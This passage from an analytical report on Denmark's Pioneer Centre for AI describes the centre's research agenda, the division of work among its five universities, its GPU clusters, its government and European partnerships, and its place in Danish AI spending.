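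In research on networks, the centre reports that a team from the IT University studied highways in the 50 largest American cities and "proved" that they limit social connections between neighbourhoods. It calls this the first study to quantify the effect. "Proved" is a strong word, because American planners often built highways along existing racial and economic boundaries, so people on the two sides may already have had few friends in common. Comparing friendships before and after construction would give better evidence, but data on social ties from the 1950s and 1960s is scarce.

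Researchers at the centre added people's impressions of how wines taste to an algorithm's training data and found that the algorithm could predict which wines a person would like.

### How far the agenda covers AI safety

Several of the centre's research topics fall under AI safety, broadly defined as making AI systems reliable and preventing harm. The Danish National Research Foundation's original description of the AI theme included secure and privacy-preserving algorithms and interpretable machine learning. The aims of all seven groups include explainability, fairness and novelty detection, and the centre has programmes on data privacy and trustworthy AI.

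The Pioneer Centre for AI's page on Isabelle Augenstein lists 36 of her papers, many on fact-checking, bias and explanations. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* examines whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. This matters to anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its explanations. Other papers measure how well language models write persuasive text, and examine "dual use", the problem that people can use language technology built for good purposes to do harm.

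The centre shows much less interest in the risks of the most advanced models, such as deceiving their developers or escaping human control. These risks do not appear among the four shared aims, in the names of the 17 programmes or in the titles of Augenstein's papers. One of the centre's affiliates, Esben Kran, co-directs Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, but this does not mean the centre has a research programme on these risks.

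## How the centre works with universities, government and European networks

The five universities employ the centre's researchers, and each does its own hiring with its part of the grant. The secretariat, which includes a chief operating officer, is in the University of Copenhagen's computer science department. According to the centre, DTU employs the secretariat's innovation manager and computing manager.

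### How the universities divide the work

| University | Co-leads | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 7 | Hosts the centre, its secretariat and Belongie's laboratory |
| DTU | 3 | Employs the innovation and computing managers and runs a computing cluster |
| Aarhus | 2 | Research on machine learning and extended reality |
| Aalborg | 2 | Runs three servers for the centre |
| IT University | 2 | Helped devise the centre; research on eye tracking |

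The IT University is the smallest of the five, but it was involved from the start. Dan Witzner Hansen, now a co-lead, helped develop the idea of the centre with colleagues from Copenhagen and DTU, as Kickbusch reported in *IT-Universitetet bliver en del af nyt pionercenter* (2021). He studies what computers can learn from people's eyes, and thought this research would fit into two of the collaboratories and let him work with experts on its ethics. Peter Sestoft, the head of computer science, hoped for joint PhD training and closer contact with medicine, law and the humanities. This contact mattered more to the IT University than to Copenhagen or Aarhus because it has no medical or law faculty.

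Kaj Grønbæk, who headed Aarhus's computer science department, said in Aarhus University's *DKK 350 million will take Danish artificial intelligence research to new heights* that his university would focus on machine learning and extended reality. Aarhus's two co-leads work on causality and extended reality, which is close to that plan. Aalborg University's *Run jobs on special access nodes* lists three servers at Aalborg, and any researcher affiliated with the centre can request access to them.

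Staff numbers for the whole centre are hard to find. The clearest partial count, the University of Copenhagen's *Staff in the Pioneer AI Section*, listed 35 people in March 2026: four professors, two assistant professors, six postdocs, 12 PhD fellows, five research assistants, five guest researchers and one external PhD student. It leaves out everyone at the other four universities and Copenhagen co-leads in other sections, such as Isabelle Augenstein. The Observatory's 60 workspaces could not hold the centre's staff from all five universities, and Aarhus and Aalborg are hours away by train, so researchers from outside Copenhagen probably do most of their daily work on their home campuses.

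The Pioneer Centre for AI gives a much larger figure on its homepage, 1,408 researchers, but this appears to be the number of people in its directory of affiliates. The directory includes many academics from Danish universities outside the partnership, and people from companies such as LEGO and the design software firm Uizard. Researchers become affiliates by filling in a profile and asking the centre's staff to approve it. The figure therefore measures the reach of the network, and most of these people have other jobs.

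### Computing power

Affiliation is useful partly because it gives researchers access to the centre's computers. AI research needs graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The centre has three main installations, all with Nvidia H100 GPUs, which it describes in its user guides *P1 DTU HPC*, *P1 NGC HPC* and *P1 Gefion HPC*.

| Installation | H100 GPUs | Data | Main restriction |
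|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at DTU | 16 | Non-personal only | Two GPUs per job, for up to 72 hours |
| Cluster at the National Genome Centre | 14 | Personal data | No direct internet connection |
| "Sandbox" on the Gefion supercomputer | 16 | Personal data, by agreement | Normally four GPUs per person |

The cluster at the National Genome Centre, a state body that stores genetic data for the health service, is the natural place for the Danish health records that Belongie gave as a reason for the centre. Each project needs a signed agreement that names the genome centre as data processor, and a high-risk project also needs an assessment of the risks to the people whose data it uses. Researchers cannot install software from the internet in the usual way, and administrators supervise file transfers. According to Pioneer Centre for AI's *Computing*, the centre planned to have this cluster ready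 in the last quarter of 2024, more than three years into the grant.

A board with one member from each university governs the centre's computing resources. Researchers can also fund a server, which the centre can buy and connect to a shared cluster. Those who paid for it have priority, and others may use it when it is idle. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *About P1 Compute Resources* gives the example of a server with two A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model, which costs about DKK 300,000. This arrangement keeps expensive chips in use but favours groups that have already won grants elsewhere.

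The three installations have 46 H100s in total, enough to run many small experiments or adapt an existing model, but far too few to train a large language model from scratch. Gefion has 1,528, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Gefion HPC (Partner)*, so the centre's sandbox is about 1% of the machine. Researchers use the sandbox to test a program on the same type of chip they would use for a full-scale run, which needs separate funding, such as a computing voucher from the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

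The Novo Nordisk Foundation announced Gefion together with Nvidia in 2024, and the centre's researchers helped design it. In a presentation that year, the foundation quoted researchers at the centre as saying they were "often forced to collaborate with foreign colleagues" to carry out their own ideas, because they lacked GPUs (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2024).

Belongie's own group had trained models on several kinds of satellite and other Earth observation data, with promising early results in mapping carbon stocks and species abundance. In Pioneer Centre for AI's *Gefion Enables the Visionary Ambition of AI Moonshots*, Belongie said that Gefion could scale this work up by orders of magnitude and that he would apply for time on it. He also called machine-learning researchers "an odd bunch" of customers, because they often run experiments on a hunch to find out what they need.

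The voucher system fits less well with that way of working because applicants have to justify a large experiment before running it. It also gives the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which provides 15% of the grant, a disproportionately large influence over the centre's biggest experiments. Researchers can apply for time on other European supercomputers, which limits this influence but does not remove it.

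### Government and national partners

The centre's closest link to government is the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA), which the government launched in April 2025. Belongie is one of CAISA's chief researchers. The universities of Copenhagen and Aalborg lead CAISA, and the other three universities behind the pioneer centre also take part.

CAISA does research and gives advice on the use of AI in society, while the pioneer centre does basic research on AI itself. According to the OECD's *Pionercenter for kunstig intelligens*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, the government wanted CAISA to give public authorities and companies a single place to get advice on using AI in practice. It also asked CAISA to evaluate and monitor generative AI, and to work closely with the pioneer centre. For example, the pioneer centre would study how a model can recognise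 that a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine, while CAISA would look at whether a hospital should buy the model and how it should check the results.

The pioneer centre's work overlaps with CAISA's. The centre has its own programmes on AI in society and participatory AI, and the two institutions share universities and at least one senior researcher. Shared staff can bring technical knowledge into public advice quickly. But people whose field depends on AI funding also have a stake in the government seeing AI as useful, so CAISA's advice will be more credible if some of its advisers have no such stake.

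The centre also names two national research organisations as partners. The Danish Data Science Academy funds and trains young researchers in data science, and the Digital Research Centre Denmark (DIREC) connects university computer science departments with each other and with industry. The centre's directory lists Sebastian Weichwald, co-lead of the causality group, and at least one PhD candidate at Copenhagen as affiliated with both the centre and the academy. The centre says only that its partners support its research and teaching, and gives no figures for money or joint projects with either organisation.

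At the University of Copenhagen, the centre is now part of UCPH AI, which coordinates the university's AI work and gives companies and public bodies a single point of contact. The university's *UCPH AI Package* calls the pioneer centre "Denmark's national centre for basic research in artificial intelligence" and lists it separately from CAISA. As host, the university has an interest in this description, but the centre's five-university structure and national funding support it.

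In August 2026, the university announced that Professor Morten Axel Pedersen would become its first vice-prorector for AI, a three-year post from 1 September, and that it would invest DKK 110 million in AI. B.T.'s *KU ansætter viceprorektor i kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the money is for using AI in teaching and studying its effects on society. Neither purpose is the centre's main task.

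### ELLIS and the Nordic countries

Belongie became president of the ELLIS network in 2025, succeeding Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher who co-founded ELLIS and was its first president. Belongie had been on the board since 2022. Earlier in 2025, the network's members had elected a new nine-person board for a two-year term (ELLIS, 2025), and the network announced his presidency on 27 October.

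According to ELLIS's *American AI expert sets his sights on Europe* (2025), the network was founded in 2018 and, when Belongie became president, had 43 sites in 16 countries and a European programme for PhD students and postdocs. The sites are parts of universities and institutes with their own budgets, so the president has more influence over the network's priorities than over anyone's research. The centre probably benefits mainly through recruitment. Belongie advises students curious about Europe to look through the list of ELLIS members and talk to people in its PhD programme.

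Belongie argued for a permanent ELLIS office in Brussels when he visited the site on 15 October 2026. According to ELLIS, he said the office would let researchers deal more directly with policymakers and bring scientific views into debates on European AI. It will be near the European Parliament, in a shared building called the European Tech Embassy that is due to open in early 2027. Belongie did not tie his argument to any particular law or budget.

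Belongie has also helped bring conferences to the region. He was general chair of EurIPS 2025 in Copenhagen, a European meeting for machine-learning researchers, and of the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision in nearby Malmö, Sweden. The University of Copenhagen says the centre can also work with leading groups abroad through ELIAS, a second European network, which works on AI and sustainability.

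Belongie's personal website lists a Nordic AI partnership alongside ELLIS but does not describe its members or work. A more concrete Nordic link is Robert Jenssen, a professor in Copenhagen's Pioneer AI section who also has a post at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway.

### The centre's weight in Danish AI

Figures for the centre's effect on Danish AI are incomplete:

- **People trained:** The first group of PhD students was due to start across the partner universities in autumn 2022, according to Aalborg University. A Danish PhD normally takes three years, so many of them should have finished by now, but the centre does not publish a total.
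- **Faculty recruited:** There is no total here either. The directory includes Theodora Kontogianni, a tenure-track assistant professor with affiliations to both DTU and the centre.
- **Companies started:** The centre does not list any spin-out companies. Several founders are affiliates, but this does not mean that their companies came out of its research.
- **Grants won:** Roberta Sinatra, co-lead of the networks group, won a European Research Council grant to study how AI affects the production and spread of scientific knowledge, as the Pioneer Centre for AI reported. Kasper Hornbæk's Villum grant is another example.

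Grants like these show that the co-leads are strong researchers. They are weaker evidence that the centre made a difference, because it chose people who were already successful and might have won the money anyway.

The centre's grant averages DKK 27 million a year, and three Danish commitments from the second half of 2026 are each several times that amount. The commitments will be spent over different or unclear periods, so the last column shows how many years each would fund the centre at its average rate.

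| Commitment in 2026 | DKK million | Years of the centre's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in Gefion's operator | 500 | 18 |
| Three new Carlsberg Foundation centres | 150 | 5.5 |
| University of Copenhagen's AI investment | 110 | 4 |

The largest sum, DKK 500 million, is for computing. A new group of owners invested it in November in the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, which runs the Gefion supercomputer, according to B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026). The aims include creating businesses and jobs and providing secure AI for public institutions, according to Euronews' *Denmark wants its AI supercomputer to power new businesses and jobs* (2026). The investment is larger than the Pioneer Centre's entire 13-year grant, although investors may hope to earn their money back, while a research grant is not repaid.

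The Carlsberg Foundation, one of the pioneer centre's five funders, gave DKK 150 million to three new centres in September to mark its 150th anniversary. Only one of them, the subject of Carlsbergfondet's *Thinking With Machines* (2026), is about generative AI, and it studies human thinking. If the money were split evenly, that centre would get DKK 50 million, about a seventh of the pioneer centre's grant.

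In 2021, Kickbusch called the centre the most ambitious investment in AI research ever made in Denmark. Its grant is still larger than the Carlsberg and University of Copenhagen commitments combined, and neither of those is mainly for basic research on AI methods. The centre therefore remains important in its own field, but it accounts for only a small part of what Denmark now spends on AI. Danish researchers also build models elsewhere. The Alexandra Institute, a research and technology organisation, is developing Danish language models with the universities of Aarhus, Copenhagen and Southern Denmark, and companies and authorities will be able to use the models freely, according to the OECD.

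There seems to be little published criticism of the centre itself. The main objection came before it existed, when Aarhus University asked for open competition and the ministry defended a direct search. The centre's own researchers made the complaint about GPUs, which concerned Danish computing in general and has been partly addressed by Gefion. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the centre is doing well, because many of the Danish academics best able to judge its work are affiliates and five of the country's eight universities receive part of its grant.
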